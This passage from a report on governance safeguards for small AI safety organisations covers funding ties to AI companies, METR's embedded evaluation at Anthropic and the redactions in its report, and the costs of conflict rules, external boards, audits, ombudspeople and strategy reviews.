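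Anthropic itself has also committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the listing price, 5% is worth about $75 billion. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, but it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a group that refuses money from AI companies should also refuse the fund's money.

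### Ties on a map

In his November 2026 post, Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of the connections between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the evaluators in the twelve-member AI Evaluator Forum. In his summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all of them. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker in the same field.

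Bak-Coleman calls the map incomplete and names the Center for Democracy and Technology as one of a few exceptions to the pattern. He used AI extensively to build it and asks readers to report mistakes. The map is a good place for outsiders to look for ties worth asking about. But a reader who knows only that a charity funds an evaluator can infer little about the charity's influence, which is probably small if it provides 2% of the budget and large if it provides 65%. Evaluators could answer much of his criticism by publishing the percentage of their budget that each funder provides.

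In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts on its AI panel after a similar complaint about ties to donors. A member can fill out a declaration of interests completely and still leave out this kind of tie, because the forms usually cover who pays the member but seldom who pays the member's employer. A small group can add one question to its own form, asking members to name their employer's three largest funders and any stakes they know those funders hold in AI companies.

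### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR has never taken cash from AI companies, but it once had a looser rule about gifts from their employees. According to METR's *FYI*, a fundraising post that seems to date from 2025, it would accept gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR listed this as one of its conflicting incentives. It was trying to hire researchers whom the companies could pay far more.

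METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all such gifts. Under the old rule, group B could have accepted nearly $2 million a year from Anthropic's staff. No single executive could have stopped those gifts, but a harsh report on Anthropic might have offended many of the donors at once.

METR can afford a strict funding rule. Its *Updates* record that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than eight times what it spent in 2024. A less famous group with the same rule might have to lay off staff. METR's donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. Its website names these donors but doesn't list the amount each gave, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any of them.

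Gyges tried to trace $10 million that METR received from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would go to METR, but admits he can't prove it.

Calculating a funder's share doesn't require proving its intent. If Coefficient Giving paid for the whole programme, all $10 million counts towards its share. That is about 14% of the $71 million in recent commitments, far below the 65% in group B's case. This grant is therefore weak support for Gyges's claim that METR's finances are not meaningfully independent of Anthropic.

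Gyges's objection to free tokens is better. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for model use. METR uses its free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars, so accepting them is much like accepting cash.

Whether METR should accept free tokens from AI companies depends on how it uses them. If an evaluator had to buy tokens to test Anthropic's model, its donors would be paying the company being tested, so free tokens for that purpose are reasonable. But free tokens for everyday programming work like a grant, because they save METR money it would otherwise spend. A small group can limit free tokens to tests of the provider's own models, buy the rest, and publish the list-price value of everything it accepted.

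### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its internal tools, along with company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the employees' conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) put more weight on Anthropic's power to require redactions. Both descriptions are accurate, and a report METR published three weeks later shows why the difference matters.

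METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

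Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR could publish those conclusions freely, and it had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

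Anthropic explained that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible, and a safety group should care about it. But a company could give the same reason for removing embarrassing evidence, and readers can't tell which kind is missing. In its notice, METR at least warns readers that they are relying on its judgement. Without the notice, they might think they had seen the best evidence.

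METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had somewhat weaker protections. The companies could not approve or block the public report, an improvement on older contracts that required METR to submit some reports for approval. But METR let any company leave silently until that company approved the release of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left.

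METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it admitted that this influenced its decision to accept the silent exit option, as well as smaller decisions such as how hard to fight particular redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite this.

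Any careful author leaves out claims they can't defend, but avoiding comparisons between companies is a bigger concession, because a legislator or customer may want to know which company has the weakest safeguards. Few organisations would have admitted this, and the admission makes METR more believable on other points. Readers still can't tell how different the report would have been if METR had not needed the companies' goodwill.

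### Gyges against METR

Gyges wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September 2026, in response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted frontier AI companies to admit embedded evaluators such as METR, and cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges's answer was a flat no, partly because of METR's finances and its staff's friendships. Gyges also argued that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can send METR away whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

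METR has often described its role more modestly than Amodei did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes an older statement in which METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. That statement is about early, informal pilots, so it doesn't establish what METR is doing now. But METR also wrote that its pilot with the four companies was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR and Gyges largely agree on that point, and the criticism applies mostly to Amodei's comparison, though Gyges also blames METR for not correcting it.

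The November report adds new evidence relevant to Gyges's argument. METR told the public about the redactions when Anthropic was about to list its shares, which an evaluator afraid of losing its access would have been tempted to avoid. Having few staff also matters less for a narrow question, because two or three people can learn a good deal from fifteen interviews in eleven weeks, though they can't monitor a company of thousands. AI companies still control evaluators' access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, can't deal with the way the hope of future access influences current evaluations.

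METR can examine Anthropic's internal workings and question what it finds, but it has no power to stop anything. This is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for regulation. A small group in the same position can add to its contract a right to approve, or publicly correct, the company's description of the group's work. It could also have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest, as Gyges suggested to METR. A group that already pays for an integrity audit could add this review to it.

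### When an AI company is an investor

A lab that sells shares can become dependent on an AI company in another way. Goodfire is a for-profit lab that studies what happens inside AI models. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns its Goodfire shares, it has a financial interest in a firm that examines its main competitor from the inside.

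Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1 as requiring Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake but not as forbidding the arrangement. He also acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment could in principle bias the assessment in either direction, since Goodfire might judge OpenAI harshly to please an investor or mildly to keep OpenAI as a partner. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment, which Goodfire had announced, and chose the firm anyway.

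When an AI company invests in a small lab, the rights attached to its shares may matter more than the size of its stake. Investors often receive regular financial accounts, and some can send an observer to board meetings. Even an honest investor could then learn which tests the lab is running for a competitor. A lab that has already taken such an investment should publish the size of the stake and any rights attached to it, and withhold information about its work with other companies from the investor.

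Refusing the money is simpler, and Apollo Research's rules prohibit investment from AI companies. How hard it is to refuse depends on what other investors offer. If a two-person lab is raising $3 million and an AI company offers $500,000 of it, the lab has to replace a sixth of the round. If the company is the only investor, refusing may mean staying a nonprofit or closing.

### What the safeguards cost

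The table gives planning estimates for group B, with the cheapest safeguards first.

| Safeguard | Cost to group B | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of refused access | About an hour per refusal | The company may stop talking to the group |
| Publication of funders | About 10 hours a year | Some private donors may leave |
| Publication rights in contracts | About $4,000 for a lawyer, once | The company may refuse to sign |
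| Multi-year unrestricted grants | Negotiating time | The funder has to agree |
| Ban on gifts from AI company employees | $400,000 a year, if they give 10% of income | Small groups may be unable to replace the money |
| Reserves for a year without the main funder | Another $1.1 million | Saving it takes years |
| Cap of 40% on one funder's share | $1 million a year from new donors | The group may have to shrink |

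A notice of refused access can be two sentences long. It gives the date of the request, what the group asked for, and the company's answer, including any reason. The company may have a good reason, such as a security problem it is still fixing. If a project covers several companies, the group should announce the participants at the start so that outsiders can tell if one withdraws. The group also has to check that its confidentiality agreements allow such notices.

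When B publishes its funders, it should give the percentage of its income that comes from each, including indirect funding: "The foundation provides 45% of our income directly and about 20% through a regranter." It can ask every donor who gives more than a tenth of its income about stakes in AI companies, and publish the answers. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for letting evaluators' donors keep such stakes undisclosed. Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, so B can accept anonymous gifts, limit them to 5% of its income, and give the donors' names to its external board members.

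The contract with an AI company needs more thought. METR's agreements suggest several clauses, and its difficulties suggest a few more:

- The group may publish its conclusions without the company's approval.
- The company may redact only information in listed categories, such as security details, trade secrets and personal data. It has ten working days to do so, after which the group may publish.
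- The group may describe what kind of evidence is missing and say whether its conclusions depend on it.
- A person whom both sides accept, such as a retired judge, reads any disputed passage and decides.
- If the company ends the access early, the group may publish the date and the stated reason.

The risk of losing the work matters more than the lawyer's fee. A company that dislikes these terms can choose another evaluator, and group A has much less bargaining power than METR. Several small groups could agree to insist on the same terms, which would make it harder for a company to pick whichever evaluator demands the least. Small groups also have slightly more leverage than before, because the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

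A multi-year grant protects B by giving it time to find other donors. Suppose the foundation promises three years of unrestricted funding and a year's notice if it won't renew. If the promise also covers the money that goes through the regranter, B would have about 19 months, counting its reserves, instead of seven. The foundation should be able to end the grant early only for listed reasons, such as fraud. These terms limit its freedom to move its money elsewhere, so it may offer less per year, and B might reasonably accept a slightly smaller grant.

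A ban on gifts from AI company employees makes most sense for groups that test or grade the companies. A group that runs reading courses could accept the gifts and disclose them. Either way, the board should decide before spring, when many Anthropic employees will be free to give away their shares, because a rule is much harder to adopt once someone has offered a gift. The ban should also cover spouses, company-owned funds, and former employees who still own shares. Pooled funds are the hardest to handle. A nonprofit can ask a regranter to keep employees' gifts out of its grant, but the regranter will then use those gifts elsewhere, which frees up other money for the nonprofit, so the request changes little except the bookkeeping.

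To survive a full year without the foundation, B needs $2.6 million in reserves, or $1.1 million more than it has. If it saves 5% of its income, or $200,000 a year, it will take five and a half years to raise the difference. It should keep the money in cash or government bonds, and sell any donated AI shares as soon as it receives them. Otherwise, a fall in AI share prices would reduce its reserves at the same time as its donors' wealth.

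The cap is by far the most expensive safeguard. To reduce the foundation's share from 65% to 40% without cutting spending, B would have to raise $1 million a year from other donors. If it couldn't raise any of that and still obeyed the cap, it could accept only about $930,000 from the foundation on top of its other $1.4 million. Its budget would fall by 42%, and it would probably have to lay off six of its 15 staff. Working toward 40% over several years is more sensible than imposing the cap immediately.

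A funder who can refuse to renew a grant is sometimes the only outsider able to stop a failing group. A group with large reserves, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, can carry on without a funder's approval. That freedom is valuable to a group with an unpopular but correct idea, but it also lets a group continue after it has stopped being useful. The less B depends on its funders, the more it needs external board members who are willing to close it.

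## Choosing a set of checks that a small budget can carry

A board that wants all five checks has to fund them from one budget, even if each looks affordable on its own. In a small group, the director and one operations manager will probably do most of the paperwork.

### A first-year budget

The figures below are planning estimates, with staff time in eight-hour days.

| Check | Group A | Group B | Group C | Assumptions |
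|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest rules | $0–$1,000; 2 days | $0–$1,000; 3 days | $0–$2,000; 5 days | Each form takes 45 minutes to fill in and review, and the policy takes a day to write. The upper figure pays a lawyer to read it. |
| External board members | $1,000–$3,000; 7 days | $2,000–$7,000; 9 days | $4,000–$19,000; 14 days | Members work for free. The lower figure is insurance, and the upper one adds a fund for outside advice. |
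| Integrity audit | $5,000–$6,900; 2 days | $10,000–$13,900; 3 days | $20,000–$27,800; 6 days | The lower figure is for an examiner the external members hire, the upper one for an examiner from a pool. Staff spend an hour for every two the examiner works. |
| Ombudsperson | $3,000–$4,900; 2 days | $4,600–$6,300; 3 days | $8,000–$9,300; 5 days | The lower figure is a share of a ten-group contract, the upper one a separate contractor. Setting up the contract takes a day, and each employee spends an hour on an introduction. |
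| Strategy review | $4,000; 4 days | $12,000; 6 days | $18,000; 8 days | Reviewers work 20, 60 and 90 hours at $200 an hour. Staff write the statement and give interviews. |
| Total | $13,000–$19,800; 17 days | $28,600–$40,200; 24 days | $50,000–$76,100; 38 days | |
| Fees as a share of spending | 1.3%–2.0% | 0.7%–1.0% | 0.3%–0.5% | |

The board takes the most staff time. Board coordinators told Wise and Gooen that they spent about 20 hours before each meeting on papers and questions, and 10 hours on members who joined or left. Those figures seem to come from an organisation of about 40 staff, so C's budget includes them in full for four meetings a year. B's budget assumes half as much time per meeting, and A's assumes a quarter. Recruiting the first external members adds three days for each group.

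The ombudsperson may cost less than the table suggests. The International Ombuds Association's *Request for Proposals (RFP)* (2020) offered at most $12,000 for a year of service to the association's own members. According to the association's *IOA's Ombuds Program*, the job now takes about 10 hours a month. If it took as long in 2020, the pay was at most $100 an hour, compared with the $250 assumed here. But ombudspeople may charge their own profession less than they charge other clients.

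Staff time costs about as much as the fees. If each employee works 220 days a year, A's 17 days are 1.3% of its working time. Fees and staff time together take up about 3% of A's resources, about 1.5% of B's and just under 1% of C's.

The budget leaves out the financial audit that B and C already need by law, and emergencies such as the $9,000 investigation at group A.

### What each group should adopt first

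Some measures cost almost nothing, and any group can adopt them this month. A group can collect declarations of interest, list the actions that need outside approval, publish each funder's share of its income, and hold the last 15 minutes of every board meeting without the director.

Group A should spend its first year on conflict rules, external board members and a strategy review. Together these cost $5,000 to $8,000 and take 13 staff days. Conflict declarations come first because they show which board candidates are really external. The external members come next because a reviewer needs someone other than the founder to report to. A strategy review is more urgent than an integrity audit because a group of six usually has only one or two programmes, so a mistaken plan could waste most of its budget. Until A has an ombudsperson, an external board member can take complaints. In its second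 year, A can join a shared ombuds contract and an audit pool. If an ombuds firm offers free service, A should accept it in the first year.

Group B can manage all five in one year. The ombudsperson should start before the integrity audit, because an examiner's questions may prompt staff to raise worries. The strategy review comes last so that the reviewers can read what the examiner found about B's public claims. If B is about to launch something irreversible, the review should happen earlier.

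C already pays for a financial audit, so its first step is to let the external board members choose the auditor and receive the report, which doesn't raise the fee. The ombudsperson should follow soon after the conflict rules, because a group of 35 can expect one or two cases a year. C saves only about $1,300 by sharing an ombudsperson and pays $7,800 more for a pooled audit than for one it arranges itself, so its reason for joining the pool would be independence.

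Other arrangements work only when several groups share them. A single group with one examiner can't assign examiners by lot, and an ombudsperson who serves only one group can't hide which group a concern came from.

### Twelve months at group B

| Month | What B does | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| January | Adopts the conflict rules and the sign-off list, collects declarations, advertises two external board seats | 4 |
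| February | Interviews candidates and calls referees | 2 |
| March | Appoints the external members, writes their powers into the bylaws, gives them access to the accounts; board meeting | 2 |
| April | Names an external member as complaints contact and signs the ombuds contract | 1 |
| May | Introduces the ombudsperson to all staff, without managers in the room | 2 |
| June | Board meeting: external members settle the audit list, and the pool draws an examiner | 1 |
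| July | Gives the examiner the documents she asks for | 2 |
| August | Corrects factual errors; the examiner sends the report to the external members | 1 |
| September | Board meeting on the audit; staff write the strategy statement, and external members choose reviewers | 4 |
| October | Reviewers read papers and interview staff | 2 |
| November | Reviewers deliver their verdict, and the board drafts its reply | 1 |
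| December | Board meeting: publishes the verdict and reply, appraises the director, sets next year's dates | 2 |

The board search is the step most likely to run late. If B has no external board members by June, it should postpone the audit and the review rather than let the director choose who carries them out.

### Doing less and saying so

A small group that adopts only some of the checks needs a way to justify leaving out the rest. The Charity Governance Code, a voluntary standard for British charities, provides one. Its steering group published the current edition on 3 November 2025 and called it the most significant update since 2017 (Civil Society, *‘Significantly refreshed’ Charity Governance Code published*, 2025). A single 47-page text now covers charities of every size (Stone King, a law firm, 2025).

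The Charity Governance Code's *Good governance helps charities achieve their goals* sets out eight principles that every charity should follow and 41 outcomes it should try to achieve, one of which is that trustees identify and manage conflicts of interest. The suggested processes are optional, and some won't suit charities with few or no staff. A charity can "apply or explain", which means adopting a suggested practice or saying what it does instead. A short statement in the annual report is enough. Group A might write: "We have three board members because we have only six staff. We plan to have five board members by 2028. We have no ombudsperson, so complaints about the director go to an external board member, whose address is on our website."

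The Good Governance Steering Group's *Charity Governance Code* (2025) suggests boards of five to 12 people, a register of interests, a whistleblowing policy and outside scrutiny of the accounts. It expects a governance handbook, an outside evaluation of the board every three years and board oversight of the auditor's appointment only from large charities. A small group with strong convictions should still have its board oversee the auditor's appointment.

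The Code doesn't recommend an ombudsperson or outside review of strategy, so a charity could follow all of it and still lack two of the five checks. Trustees can also serve for nine years under the Code before they need a rigorous review, which is a long time in a field where board members and directors easily become friends.

Ireland uses fixed lists instead. The Charities Regulator's *Charities Governance Code launched* describes 32 core standards for all charities and 17 more for those with high incomes, many employees or complex structures. Outsiders can more easily check compliance with a fixed list. An "apply or explain" code suits unusual groups, but it relies on honest explanations.

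Neither approach reduces a board's legal duties. *Small charities why size is no excuse for non compliance* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says trustees' duties are fundamentally the same whether a charity has £5,000 or £50 million in the bank. ICAEW also offers free online training for trustees and a free site where charities can advertise for finance volunteers, which a group of A's size could use to find a treasurer.

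### Sharing through a fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor spreads the cost of accounts, contracts and filings over many projects. Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue. Group A would pay $50,000 to $100,000, several times the price of all five checks, so it shouldn't join a sponsor for the checks alone. Larger groups gain less from a sponsor once they can hire their own specialists, according to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, whose author works for a fiscal sponsor.

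A sponsor can also tie several AI safety groups to one organisation. In 2023 Rethink Priorities sponsored seven projects, including Apollo Research and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. If Epoch had wanted to criticise Apollo's tests, the same sponsor would have been responsible for both sides of the dispute. The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for new AI safety groups, lists a general sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, with over 600 projects worldwide. Such a sponsor has little reason to protect anyone in AI safety, though with so many projects it has little time to notice that one project's strategy is failing.

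### Sharing an ombudsperson

Ten groups writing a joint ombuds contract could adapt the sample documents in *IOA's Guide for Setting Up a Conference Ombuds Program*, from the International Ombuds Association. They could also borrow terms from the association's own programme. The association's members can choose between two ombudspeople, and its board receives a written report each year that identifies nobody. The association promises never to call the ombudsperson to testify about confidential conversations, and people who use the service accept the same rule. Each of the ten groups should make that promise in the contract, because otherwise a director of one group could try to obtain the ombudsperson's testimony in a lawsuit.

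After a series of sexual abuse scandals, international aid groups considered a much larger version, an international ombuds office. *International Ombuds for Humanitarian and Development Aid Scoping Study* (Hilhorst, Naik and Cunningham, 2018), written for the Dutch foreign ministry, drew on interviews with 76 people and proposed a small office with a list of specialists on call. Its authority would come from donors' conditions, voluntary agreement and moral pressure. Carolei agreed in *An International Ombudsman to make non-governmental organizations more accountable* (2022) that such an office would fill a gap, but saw many legal and practical obstacles.

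That office would have handled complaints from aid recipients across many countries. A contract among ten employers is far simpler, but two of the study's findings still apply. Few people use a complaints channel unless somebody keeps publicising it, so one introduction in May isn't enough. A shared office also works best when each organisation already handles complaints itself.

### Sharing reviewers, and the overlap that follows

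The administrator of an audit pool could also keep a list of strategy reviewers, with one declaration form and one standard fee. The aid sector already has a shared examiner, HQAI, a nonprofit that audits aid groups against a common standard. From 2025, HQAI reduced the price of a full audit cycle by up to 20% for smaller organisations. An AI safety pool should also copy HQAI's independent channel for complaints about HQAI itself, so that groups that suspect an examiner of bias can complain to someone other than the administrator who recruited her.

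Sharing examiners can recreate the overlap that external checks are supposed to remove. Suppose an examiner in the pool does good work for group B. Group A then invites her onto its board, and group C hires her to review its strategy. Each choice is sensible, but within two years she has a stake in the reputations of all three groups, and their staff may hesitate to criticise her. Bak-Coleman found something similar in the AI Evaluator Forum, where the same names recurred on boards and even the websites had a similar style.

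The pool can limit this with a few rules:

- Nobody holds more than one kind of role in the pool, so an examiner can't also be a board member, ombudsperson or strategy reviewer for any of the ten groups.
- Groups don't exchange favours. If B's director reviews A's strategy, A's director can't review B's.
- An examiner takes at most three groups a year and never the same group twice in a row.
- At least half of the examiners and reviewers earn their living outside AI safety.
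- The administrator publishes a grid of all the groups and everyone who checks them.

These rules don't address shared blind spots. If ten groups use the same list of audit procedures, all ten will miss whatever the list leaves out. The external board members could replace a fifth of the list each year and not tell management what the new items are until the examiner arrives.

### What funders can do

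A funder could pay for checks on top of its grants. If six groups like A, three like B and one like C adopted all five checks, the fees would total $214,000 to $316,000 a year. That is less than 1% of the $36 million grant that, according to Stan, funds Redwood Research. With separate money, a director doesn't have to choose between paying an examiner and paying part of a researcher's salary. But groups may accept a free check they don't value, then drop it when the money ends.

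HQAI's subsidy fund deals with part of this problem. An independent committee meets twice a year and can cover up to 90% of an audit's cost, but applicants must explain how they will later pay for audits themselves. HQAI reported that the fund had helped 38 organisations since 2017. A similar fund for AI safety groups would need easier entry rules, because HQAI asks for at least five years of registration and two sets of audited accounts, and many AI safety groups have neither.

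Funders could also make checks a condition of a grant. This would reach groups that would never adopt them voluntarily, and it would spare a director from suggesting that colleagues need watching. But a group can meet the condition by writing a policy that nobody reads. A British parliamentary committee, quoted by Hilhorst and colleagues, concluded that after each scandal aid groups had adopted safeguarding policies that had "never been effectively implemented". A condition also gives more power to a funder that may already provide 65% of a group's income.

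Britain's foreign ministry offers a milder incentive. Aid groups with an HQAI certificate can reuse their audit report for large parts of the ministry's own checks, and groups without one can still apply (FCDO, 2025). An AI safety funder could likewise shorten its application form for groups with a recent integrity audit. Since many grant applications to private funders are already short, the time saved might be too little to persuade any group to get an audit.

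Funders can pay for checks or require them, but they should not choose who does the checking, because an examiner picked by the main funder may hope for more work from it. The risk is greater where the funder already has people on the board. Wise and Gooen noted that current or former staff of Open Philanthropy made up a large part of both Effective Ventures boards. The best argument for letting funders choose is that a grantmaker who has seen fifty audits knows which examiners are careless, while a director may look for a lenient one. Funders can use that knowledge to set minimum hours, fees and conflict rules, and leave the choice of examiner to a lottery.

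Even an arm's-length pool may depend on a few donors. HQAI's *Funding partners* lists five governments that provide its core funding and describes a close partnership with them. The conflict is mild because HQAI audits aid groups, not governments, but HQAI might hesitate to criticise a group that one of them favours. An AI safety pool could reduce the problem by taking no more than a quarter of its money from any one funder.

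A funder could reasonably require the cheap measures, such as declarations and published funding shares, pay for the expensive ones for three years, and read the same public summaries as everyone else.

### A one-day test for checks that exist only on paper

Insiders can often tell when a check has stopped working. For example, everyone might answer "none" on their conflict-of-interest forms two years running, the minutes might never record a recusal, or the board might accept a reviewer's advice but assign nobody to act on it. Outsiders can't see the forms, but they can look for evidence that a check has ever been used.

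| Time | What to look for | Where to look | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Each board member's ties to the director, the main funder and AI companies | Tax filings or charity register, professional profiles, other groups' websites | Most members have no visible tie |
| 1 hour | A conflict the group has disclosed | Research reports, published minutes | A dated recusal or disclosure |
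| 2 hours | Funders' shares, payments to insiders, audit results | Accounts, tax filings, audit summary | Percentages for each large funder, and an audit that found at least one fault |
| 1 hour | Where to take a complaint about the director | Website, published policies | A contact the director can't dismiss |
| 1 hour | What outsiders thought of the strategy | Published reviews and replies | A promised change that the group made on time |
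| 1 hour | Mistakes in the tester's notes | An email to the group | A prompt reply with documents |

The tester gives each of the five checks no points if there is no trace of it, one for a written policy, and two for a dated example of its use. A group with five polished policies and no examples scores five out of ten. The tester should look more closely at an unusually clean record, because a review of 25 expense claims and ten grants will usually find at least a missing receipt.

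METR would get two points for conflicts of interest because it disclosed an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. It would score lower on funding because it names its donors but not the amounts they gave.

A weak complaints channel can also be easy to spot. The American Society of Mammalogists' *Ombudspersons* (2025) states that the president appoints the ombudspersons at his or her discretion. The office is active and handled a complaint at the society's meeting in Anchorage, but a member with a complaint about the president would have good reason to hesitate to use it.

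Outsiders already run longer versions of this test, as Ahmed did with the United Nations' AI panel. But a group that protects its staff's privacy may have a good ombudsperson and publish nothing about her cases, and a dishonest group can invent a recusal. Private companies publish much less than charities, so the result for a small for-profit lab may be "can't tell". The final hour matters because online profiles go out of date and two people can have the same name.

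### Do checks drain small teams and create false confidence?

The fee is the most visible demand of a check, but the check also takes staff time. *Philanthropy Under the Microscope*, a student thesis on nonprofit audits, counts both employees' time and the work of evaluating internal controls among an audit's demands. If the director and an operations manager at A share the 17 days equally, each gives up about 4% of the working year.

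A rough calculation shows when that is too much. Suppose a serious failure costs a group a full year's spending, and four in every hundred groups have one each year. Including staff time, all five checks cost A about 3% of its resources, so they would have to prevent three-quarters of such failures to pay for themselves. Nothing in the evidence suggests that they work that well. Conflict rules and external board members alone cost A about 1%, so they would only have to prevent a quarter, as would all five checks at C. The four-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and the calculation ignores both harm to people outside the group, such as legislators it misleads, and the money a strategy review might save by ending a bad programme. Still, the calculation supports the objection for A and is a good reason for A to spread the five checks over two or more years.

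Boards can also save time by using objection windows, in which a proposal goes ahead unless a board member objects by a set date. Staff who spoke to Wise and Gooen recommended them. These windows suit routine decisions such as renewing a lease, but not anything on the sign-off list.

False confidence is the more serious problem, because it affects people who never agreed to rely on the checks, such as an employee who trusts a complaints address that nobody reads. The 2025 Charity Governance Code tries to discourage box ticking, and ICAEW's *Charity Governance Code revamp urges reflection on board behaviours* (2025) describes the shift towards boards that reflect on their own conduct. But outsiders will find it hard to verify this reflection, and a complacent board can reflect and conclude that it is doing well.

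A group can also state the limits of each check next to its result. For example, it could write, "The examiner tested 25 expense claims and ten public statements. She did not look at how managers treat staff." Funders should keep asking their own questions too, as the British foreign ministry does even when an aid group has a certificate. If a check has stopped working and the group can't afford to repair it, the group should close it and announce the closure. Otherwise, an employee may write to an ombudsperson's abandoned address and wait weeks for an answer when she could have called a lawyer or a board member.
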